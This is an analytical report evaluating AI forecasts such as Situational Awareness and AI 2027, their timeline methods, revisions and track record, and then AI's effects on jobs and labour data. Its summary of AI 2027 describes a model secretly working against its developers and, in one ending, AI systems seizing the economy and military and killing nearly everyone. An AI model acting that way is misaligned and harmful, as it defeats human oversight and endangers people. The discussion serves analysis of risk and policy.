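Aschenbrenner's essay series, which runs to about 165 pages, mainly extrapolates from past AI progress. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He attributed most of the improvement to growth in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that each grows about threefold a year, so effective compute grows about tenfold. He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means giving a model tools, memory and time to think so that it can act as an agent and not only as a chatbot. He argued that another four years of such progress made it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that millions of copies could then make a decade of algorithmic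 progress in a year.

He also predicted that labs would start to guard their algorithms, causing freely available models to fall behind, and that computing clusters would cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. He expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028 through something like the Manhattan Project.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a narrative rather than an argument. Of its five authors, only Kokotajlo had worked at a frontier lab. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By March 2027, OpenBrain has AI that codes better than its best engineers. It develops a superhuman AI researcher later that year and superintelligence by the end of December. Along the way, China steals one of the models, and the two countries race.

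The plot splits into two endings in October 2027, after staff find evidence that the newest model is working against them and someone leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the model. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it because China is close behind. The AI systems gain control of the economy and the military, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee brings in outside researchers, shuts the model down and builds safer successors whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

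The authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would most plausibly come next, then discarded the draft and started over. They wrote the race ending first, then the slowdown ending, because they also wanted a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They said they recommended neither.

### How they arrive at dates

The timeline forecast behind *AI 2027* started from work by METR, the evaluator whose OpenAI access Kokotajlo described to the Senate. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The time horizons of the best models have grown roughly exponentially. In March 2025, METR put the doubling time at about seven months for the period since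 2019, and nearer four for the most recent models.

The next step is to choose a threshold, a task length at which AI could plausibly do a whole job. In mid-2025, the best model could handle tasks of roughly 2 hours. If the threshold is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, the task length has to grow by a factor of 83.5, which takes log₂(83.5) ≈ 6.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 45 months and gives a date in spring 2029. At four months, it takes 26 months and gives autumn 2027. Both doubling times came from the same data, so a reader could get either date by choosing how far back to start the trend line.

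The forecasters prefer the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, because a worker who fails half the time is not much use. METR found that this length was around five times shorter than the length at 50% success, which adds 2.3 doublings, or between 9 and 16 months, to the forecast.

Finally, the forecasters assume that AI will speed up its own development. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research halfway through the 45 months, the second half would take 11 months instead of 22, and the total would fall to about 34. Most of the dramatic developments in *AI 2027* depend on this assumption, which has the least data behind it.

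In August 2026 the group largely switched from time horizons to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading labs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automating a programmer's job, or whether any finite one would. The new method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at full coding automation. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

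The threshold to reach is clearer for uplift than for time horizon, but the current level is much harder to measure. Anthropic staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought that was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Using 1.04 in Kokotajlo's calculation moves the date to 2030, while using 4 and the faster doubling time of three and a half months that the staff surveys suggest moves it to mid-2027.

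### How the dates have moved

The table gives the authors' medians, the dates by which they thought an event had a 50% chance of happening. The milestones they forecast changed over time. An *automated coder* is AI that a lab would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI that a lab would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. AGI here means AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks, which is close to what this field usually calls superintelligence.

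| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 |
| July to November 2025 | AGI: about 2030 by November | AGI: 2033, then 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder: late 2029 | Automated coder: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 | Automated coder: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: end of 2028 | Slightly earlier than in April |
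| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: 2027 |

*AI 2027* (first row) is named for the single year its authors thought most likely, but their medians were already later when they published it. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing and moved to 2028 before they finished.

The forecast dates moved later through 2025, as Lifland corrected errors in the timeline model and took account of a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools than without them. Then the dates moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an automated coder from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, which alone brings the date forward by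 about six months at four months per doubling. This may have been a sound judgement, but he based it on how much a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him rather than on a measurement.

The estimate Kokotajlo gave the Senate on 30 September, about 50% by the end of 2028, matched his August forecast but was out of date within six weeks. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI development. Their individual estimates of the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

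The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. Their own model had badly underestimated the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, it had put the chance of one that large by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

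Much now depends on one report, and outsiders cannot check most of it because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other labs' models. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear right answers.

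Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first broadly endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the main explanation, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A lab whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more experimental compute. One published model implies that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would, by itself, speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

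He also doubts the staff's reports of their own speed. His earlier calculation required researchers to work seven times faster with AI. If they did, he estimates, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of them to giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount to keep the latest models, which he converts to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison was with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the speed-up over working without AI must be larger. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 7 is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on self-reports.

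The November post used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of them draw on the same few months of data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In August, Kokotajlo had been struck that three methods gave him almost the same date, but he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

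Other people who take the danger seriously have changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence. The acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, and it would be a mistake to rule out 2027, but a median forecast that moves by a year or more in a single autumn could easily move back.

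### What came true

For most of the predictions in *AI 2027*, the authors measure how fast the world is moving compared with their story, with 100% meaning that events are on schedule. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. At that rate, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in compute and staff slowed as the authors expected. By August 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

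These percentages depend on how the predictions are averaged and which ones are included. In the February grading, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about compute. In August they dropped some older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025, on which they had done badly. That was a reasonable way to measure the current pace, but it means that the rise from 65% is not entirely due to faster progress.

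The most detailed outside assessment is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and made forecasts of his own. In the table, "too fast" means the authors expected something to happen sooner, or to a greater extent, than it did.

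| Prediction in *AI 2027* or its timeline model | For | What happened | Verdict | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents sold as personal assistants, but not widely used | Mid-2025 | Broadly this | Right | Authors |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast | Authors |
| A leading lab worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast | Authors |
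| Leading lab's yearly revenue rate at $18 billion | End of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow | Authors |
| Leading US lab 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months | Lead too large | Authors |
| China merges its AI projects and rushes to acquire compute | Mid-2026 | No sign by August | Too fast | Authors |
| Chinese models about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About four months on one index | Roughly right | Authors |
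| Leading lab secure against organised criminals and insiders | Mid-2026 | Not achieved | Too optimistic | Authors |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate at $38 billion | September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow | Todd |
| Models do three-week tasks with 80% reliability | End of 2026 | On course for about six hours in October | Far too fast | Calculated from Todd |

AI 2027 was too fast on benchmarks and on what governments would do, and too slow on money. It also expected AI to become a much bigger public issue. Its authors call this their largest numerical error, since the survey they chose to measure it showed no increase, though they suspect they chose a poor survey. AI 2027 was also wrong that OpenBrain would pull away from everyone else. The plot partly depends on that long lead, because a company only two months ahead may not be able to slow down without being overtaken.

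The last row matters because the original timeline was based on time horizons. Three working weeks is about 120 hours, so a horizon of six hours would be more than four doublings short. Yet revenue is far ahead of the story, and Lifland and colleagues estimate that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead. Either the time horizon was a poor guide to how useful AI would be in research, or METR's tests have become less informative as models become too capable for them, which the authors had warned might happen. Both explanations count against a method that looked like the most rigorous part of the project.

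Other forecasters mostly did worse, and they underestimated AI progress instead of overestimating it. Todd found that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting geopolitical questions, underestimated AI more than AI experts did. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the most famous in mathematics. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though formal validation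 could take several years.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a shorter-range forecasting survey run by AI Digest, whose results were more mixed. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, against an actual 81%, but underestimated the labs' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* was therefore wrong in much the same places as other forecasters. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts of the period, and it would have prepared a legislator in 2025 better than the superforecasters' predictions.

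*Situational Awareness* is harder to grade because Aschenbrenner gave few precise figures. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to call, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. That error matters because Aschenbrenner's plan for keeping ahead of China assumed that American labs could keep their methods to themselves. If Chinese labs can publish models only a few months behind, tighter security at OpenAI would protect a much smaller lead than he imagined. His revenue forecast did well. He guessed that a large technology company might reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue around mid-2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that figure at about that time.

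None of these results tests the predictions that would matter most to a legislator. The superhuman coder was forecast for March 2027, and the takeover for later. A correct revenue forecast is some evidence that the forecaster understands the industry, but very weak evidence about whether a superintelligent system would act against its makers.

### Objections to the forecasts

In June 2025 a writer known as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. Titotal objected mainly to an assumption in one branch of the model, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years whatever its starting value.

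This makes the forecast depend strangely little on how good AI is today. Going from 2 hours to 167 hours takes about 20 months on this curve, and starting from one minute takes about 30. On an ordinary exponential with four-month doublings, the weaker starting point would add 28 months instead of 10 or 11. titotal argued that the forecasters had little evidence for a curve with such strong consequences and that the curve fitted past data poorly. titotal also noticed that a graph the forecasters had circulated did not match their model.

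Lifland accepted several of the errors and revised the model. The corrected versions gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, with a roughly 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027. He kept some acceleration, arguing that a worker who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings ought to be easier. The authors also maintained that their forecast was the best available and invited critics to produce a better one. That is a fair challenge to a rival forecaster, but titotal had argued that the model's precision was false, and that criticism can be correct even without an alternative forecast.

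Events have supported titotal's criticism of the curve more than the general scepticism that the critique encouraged. The February grading found that measured horizons were progressing at 104% of the pace of a corrected trajectory but only 66% of the pace on the faulty graph. By October they were well short of the corrected trajectory too. But AI research sped up in 2026 by more than the revised, more cautious model had allowed for.

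The forecasters did not fully agree among themselves either. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the others did, according to a copy of its post on the Longterm Wiki. The story itself does not show that one of the groups behind its dates thought they were much too early.

A deeper disagreement is about what happens after the technology exists. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compared AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings, retrain workers and change how they organised production. They argued that better models transform the world only after people build products with them and institutions adopt those products,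 which happens most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expected ordinary regulation to have time to work, and preferred making society resilient over trying to stop a hypothetical superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project answered in July 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argued that AI was already spreading unusually fast. The original scenario also contains a reply, because OpenBrain uses its AI on its own research, so the crucial steps take place inside one company and do not have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt anything. The main question is whether a lab can get from automated research to superintelligence mostly by itself, or whether it needs data and experience from the outside world, which arrive slowly. Tadepalli makes the same point about the November revision, noting that METR measured AI's effect on AI research but not this later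 step.

The evidence so far partly supports each side. Todd notes that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared, as he and most forecasters expected, and that AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect both. But they did not expect a lab's research to double in speed within a year or two, which has happened if METR is right. In a joint article in Asterisk magazine in late 2025, the two camps agreed that AI would stay a fairly normal technology until something like strong AGI arrived, and that AGI would not be normal if it did. They also agreed on transparency and outside audits.

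The last objection is that readers find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely to be true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. *AI 2027* has far more than two parts. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has a 35% chance of coming true as written.

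Repeatedly writing the most likely next step also biases the forecast toward too early a date. Suppose a project has five stages, and each has a 75% chance of taking three months and a 25% chance of taking a year. A writer who picks the likeliest outcome at every stage gets a total of 15 months, which has only a 24% chance of happening. The most likely total is 24 months, because there is a 40% chance that exactly one stage runs late. Delays in AI development are lopsided in the same way, since a stage can finish years late but only a few months early.

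On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but said it is valuable to work through specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones. He has a point, because vague warnings can't be scored, and the table of hits and misses above was possible only because the scenario was specific. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the scenario's website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were later. By then, many readers had taken the title for a prediction. The authors should have put the probability next to the title from the start.

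### Officials who have read or used them

*Situational Awareness* may have influenced official advice to Congress, but the connection is uncertain. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China does. Aschenbrenner had predicted such a project in June and used the same comparison. The essay was circulating in Republican circles by then, and Ivanka Trump, who held no office, had publicly recommended it in September. But the commission's job is to study competition with China, and it could have thought of the most famous American weapons programme without his help.

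The tabletop exercises are better documented than their influence. The authors ran about 25 before they published *AI 2027*, mainly to see how people playing the president or a lab's chief executive would behave under pressure, so at that stage the players were informing the forecast. The authors have since used the exercises to teach as well. EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project* says that participants come from academia, technology and public policy. "Public policy" could mean a committee's staff director or a junior researcher at a think tank, and any claim about influence on legislation depends heavily on which it is.

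Vance is the clearest case of a senior official using either work, because he described it himself. He told Douthat in an interview that he had read *AI 2027* and worried about some of what it covered. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. The committee in the race ending of *AI 2027* keeps its dangerous model running for the same reason.

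## Warnings about jobs and the labour data

In *AI 2027*, AI begins to take jobs in late 2026 and also creates some. Junior software engineers struggle, because the models can do everything a computer science degree teaches, while people who can manage teams of AI systems earn a fortune. The story then returns to the lab, and employment becomes a side issue. Former insiders who testify to lawmakers also talk far more about catastrophe than about jobs, and they seldom give a number or a date when they mention jobs.

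### What former insiders have said about work

Saunders told the Senate in September 2024 that AGI would bring "radical changes to the economy and employment", then turned to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither of Kokotajlo's main proposals to senators in 2026 concerned employment. Stan and Izaguirre quoted the former researchers in New York only on losing control of AI and the labs' working habits, although a council member may well have asked the researchers about jobs too.

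Hinton has said the most about job losses. On 18 November 2025 he discussed AI with Senator Sanders before an audience at Georgetown University in Washington. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying that it seems "very likely to a large number of people" that AI will cause massive unemployment. *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* (Combs, 2025) reports his argument that workers displaced by earlier technologies could move to other work, but this time there will be no other jobs to go to. Neither remark includes a figure or a deadline, so no labour statistic could prove him wrong.

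Hinton did once make a job forecast that people could check. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025, when he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but that was not enough to predict how many radiologists hospitals would employ, because radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and the number of scans can rise when they get cheaper.

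Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI's economic research team for METR in September 2025, may be the former insider best placed to testify about jobs. WIRED reported that December that he had told colleagues in a parting message the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. WIRED's sources said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects, and OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its economic research. Cunningham's complaint is about what OpenAI was willing to publish. He did not say it was hiding a forecast of mass unemployment, though a legislator could check by asking the company for its unpublished drafts.

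The most famous forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the serving chief executive of Anthropic, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. OpenAI's message to Congress has been much calmer. Chaya Nayak told a House committee in January 2026 that "some jobs will go away", but that AI was best understood as helping people do more in their existing roles (*Testimony of Chaya Nayak*, 2026). She cited OpenAI research finding that people could do up to 56% of their work tasks significantly faster with the right tools and training.

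Both executives have a commercial interest in the issue. Nayak runs OpenAI's certification programme and its planned jobs platform, so she was recommending retraining to a committee while her company was preparing to sell or supply it. Amodei's warning looks less like marketing because it invites regulation and public anger, but investors can also infer from it that Anthropic's product could replace a large part of the wage bill.

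| Speaker | Position at the time | When and where | Claim about jobs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | Former insider | September 2024, Senate | Radical changes to employment from AGI | AGI in as little as three years |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | One former insider among five authors | April 2025, *AI 2027* | AI takes some jobs and creates others | Late 2026 |
| Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | May 2025, Axios | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs; unemployment of 10% to 20% | One to five years |
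| Hinton | Former insider | November 2025, with Sanders | Massive unemployment, with no other jobs to go to | None reported |
| Nayak | Executive, OpenAI | January 2026, House committee | Some jobs will go away | None |

### Will displaced workers find other work?

Hinton's argument conflicts with the usual economic history of technology. Representative Obernolte, who sponsored the whistleblower bill in the House and has a master's degree in AI, gave the opposing view in Fox Business' *Lawmakers debate AI’s impact on white-collar jobs as disruption fears grow*. He accepted that AI will displace people and that they will need retraining and a safety net, but said the historical record shows that the idea of fewer jobs overall is "absolutely not true".

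A legislator watching only the unemployment rate would have missed most of the harm automation did to American workers from 1987 to 2016. Sanders's staff cite work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that automation displaced labour over that period faster than new tasks created demand for it. Yet unemployment in 2016 was about 5%. Much of the harm was to the pay of workers who had specialised in routine tasks, which fell relative to everyone else's.

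Both sides also extrapolate from past machines, which could do some tasks but not others. If AI stays like that, displaced workers can find other work, and Obernolte is probably right about the number of jobs. If it becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, including new tasks, history offers little guidance. The disagreement about jobs therefore depends partly on the one about timelines, and present labour market data can't settle either.

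### What the headline statistics can detect

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). Unemployment was 4.2% when Amodei made his forecast. The early end of his range has passed without any sign of the rise he described, but the range runs until May 2030. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so 10% unemployment would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work. Reaching that level by the deadline would take an increase of about 250,000 every month.

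Payrolls may have grown despite the reported fall of 6,000, because government statisticians estimate the monthly change from a sample of employers, with a margin of error of more than 100,000 in either direction. The unemployment rate is also an incomplete measure. It counts only people without jobs who have looked for work in the past four weeks or are waiting for an employer to recall them from a layoff. A graduate who gives up on finding a programming job and stays at university or takes a job in a café does not count as unemployed.

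A more direct measure is the number of layoffs that companies blame on AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of job openings and turnover typically recorded about 1.7 million layoffs and discharges a month in 2025, so the layoffs blamed on AI equal about 0.3% of that total. If all 208,000 people were still out of work, they would add about 0.12 percentage points to the unemployment rate, which is less than the normal monthly survey error in that rate.

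The count could be too high or too low. Executives who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made those workers unnecessary, while executives who have replaced a department with software may prefer to call it a restructuring. In March 2025, New York State added a box about AI and automation to the notice that employers must file before large layoffs. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of about 160 companies had ticked it.

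Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not show whether AI has created jobs on balance, because the layoffs are a total over three and a half years and many of the people laid off will have found new work. The construction figure is the number of jobs at one moment. Many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off marketing writers can take them.

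### Why a hiring freeze does not show up

The layoff counts all leave out the easiest way for a company to shrink its workforce, which is to stop replacing people who leave. Suppose a firm employs 1,000 people in customer support and 30% leave each year for the usual reasons. If the firm installs an AI system and stops replacing them, after a year it has 700 support staff and has dismissed nobody. Neither Goldman's count nor the official layoff figure would include any of the 300 lost positions. The people who left may all have better jobs. The people who lose out are the 300 others whom the firm would have hired, and they won't know it.

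Official data record changes in hiring but not their causes. American employers make a little over 5 million hires a month. If AI caused a 1% fall, there would be about 50,000 fewer hires a month, ten times the monthly layoffs attributed to AI, but the fall would still be hard to distinguish from the survey's normal fluctuations.

Economists have therefore looked for the effect in payroll records, where they can follow particular ages and occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data on millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by *exposure*, meaning how many of a job's tasks AI could do or help with. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed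 occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see the same fall. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work, and was weaker where they used it as an assistant.

The 13% is a relative figure. If one group shrinks by 6% while a comparison group grows by 8%, the first has fallen by about 13% relative to the second. The economists also compared occupations within the same firm in the same month, which rules out explanations that affect a whole firm equally, such as a technology company cutting back everywhere because borrowing had become expensive. The decline could still have come from something that hit one occupation across many firms. Companies hired far too many programmers during the pandemic, and a 2022 tax change made software development more expensive in the United States. Both would have hurt young programmers at about the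 time their employment fell.

The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause. Part of the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, before most companies had done much with it. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum later addressed part of this problem by identifying firms that had advertised for staff to bring in generative AI. Junior employment at those firms fell compared with other firms, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, not because they dismissed more. But firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways.

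Studies of the wider workforce found much smaller effects. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours, and found effects close to zero in 11 exposed occupations. These results are compatible with the American payroll study because workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the labour force, so even a severe problem for them might not show up in a national average.

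These studies suggest that by 2025 AI had probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but had not caused a general loss of work. They mostly describe a period before companies could hand whole projects to AI agents, so they are a weak guide to 2027.

### Ability compared with employment

The Remote Labor Index measures that newer ability. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as video production, architecture and data analysis. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent they tested met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude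 Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

That is a very large increase for 13 months, and the index's projects are much closer to paid work than exam questions are. But it does not mean that AI can take 41% of freelancers' jobs. The index excludes projects that involve teamwork or discussion with a client, which are a large part of many jobs. A client who gives the model 100 projects like those in the index also has to find about 59 failures. When checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, a 41% success rate saves little time. It may save a lot on a logo, which the client can judge at a glance.

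Freelancers are also the workers whom official statistics track least well. The payroll and layoff surveys cover employees, so an illustrator who loses half her clients appears in neither. She still counts as employed in the unemployment rate if she did at least an hour's paid work in the week of the survey. If the index does predict job losses, they could begin among freelancers, where Congress would be slow to see them.

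Unemployment of 4% is a fair reason to doubt that Amodei's job forecast will come true on time, but it is very weak evidence against the former insiders' main warning, that OpenAI could lose control of a model. A lab could automate its own research while most offices still work as they do today.

### The Senate report of 97 million jobs

Lawmakers are warning of job losses while the statistics are still unsettled. On 6 October 2025, minority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, directed by Sanders, the committee's ranking member, published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. The report estimates that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years, nearly two-thirds of the roughly 152 million jobs in the government's 2023 count by occupation.

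The staff got the number by asking ChatGPT to rate 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations, taken from a federal database. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had to choose whether, within ten years, technology could automate each task fully, partially, with a human involved, or not at all. The staff gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones and combined the ratings into a score. They then converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied that by the number employed in 2023.

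For example, an invented occupation might have 100,000 workers, four core tasks and two supplemental ones. A task scores 1 if it is fully automatable, 0.5 if partially and 0 if not at all, and core tasks count double. If two core tasks are fully automatable, one partially and one not at all, they contribute 2 × 2.5 = 5 points. If one supplemental task is fully automatable and the other not at all, they add 1 point. The maximum is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, so the occupation scores 60% and the method's estimate is 60,000 lost jobs.

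The last step is the weakest. If software does 60% of the work, each remaining worker can support 2.5 times as much output as before. The occupation shrinks by 60% only if demand for its output stays the same. If lower prices raise demand by half, an occupation of 100,000 workers loses 40,000 jobs instead of 60,000. If demand rises to 2.5 times its original level, it loses none. The staff's description of the method doesn't mention adjusting for demand or for new tasks. A task that needs "a human in the loop" also still takes some of a worker's time.

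The first step is also doubtful because it relies on GPT-4.1's predictions of what robots and software will be able to do in 2035, which nobody can yet check. The predictions imply that technology will replace 40% of registered nurses and 61% of janitors, which would require enormous progress in robotics. The staff cite earlier research by people at OpenAI as a model for their approach, but those researchers asked whether AI could substantially speed up a task and did not claim that every exposed job would disappear.

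The staff wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and described the result as one potential future, subject to all of ChatGPT's limitations. The headline of Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) omits this caveat and presents the estimate as a finding, although the article explains that ChatGPT produced the analysis. Losing 97 million jobs evenly over ten years would mean about 800,000 a month, some 160 times the rate of layoffs that employers have blamed on AI. Adoption could start slowly and speed up, so the comparison does not refute the estimate, but nothing in the layoff data supports it yet.

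The staff also listed companies that had praised AI while cutting jobs, but this evidence is uneven. Amazon's chief executive said AI would reduce its corporate workforce, and a JPMorgan Chase executive expected about 10% fewer operations staff over five years. The UnitedHealth and UPS examples are weaker. The summary quotes UnitedHealth as expecting AI to "direct over half of our calls", but the full sentence continues "to the best resource", which describes routing callers, not replacing the people who answer. UPS had linked its 20,000 planned cuts to carrying fewer parcels for Amazon.

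For expert opinion on the future of work, the staff turned to Amodei, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, along with studies by banks, consultants and the United Nations. None of the four counts here as a former insider. Musk helped to found OpenAI and sat on its board, but he now runs a rival lab. Bernie Sanders's Senate office used the report to introduce Hinton's conversation with Sanders in *Sanders and 'Godfather of AI' to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. That conversation may have helped Sanders publicise the report's conclusion, but it cannot have been the source, because it took place six weeks after the report.

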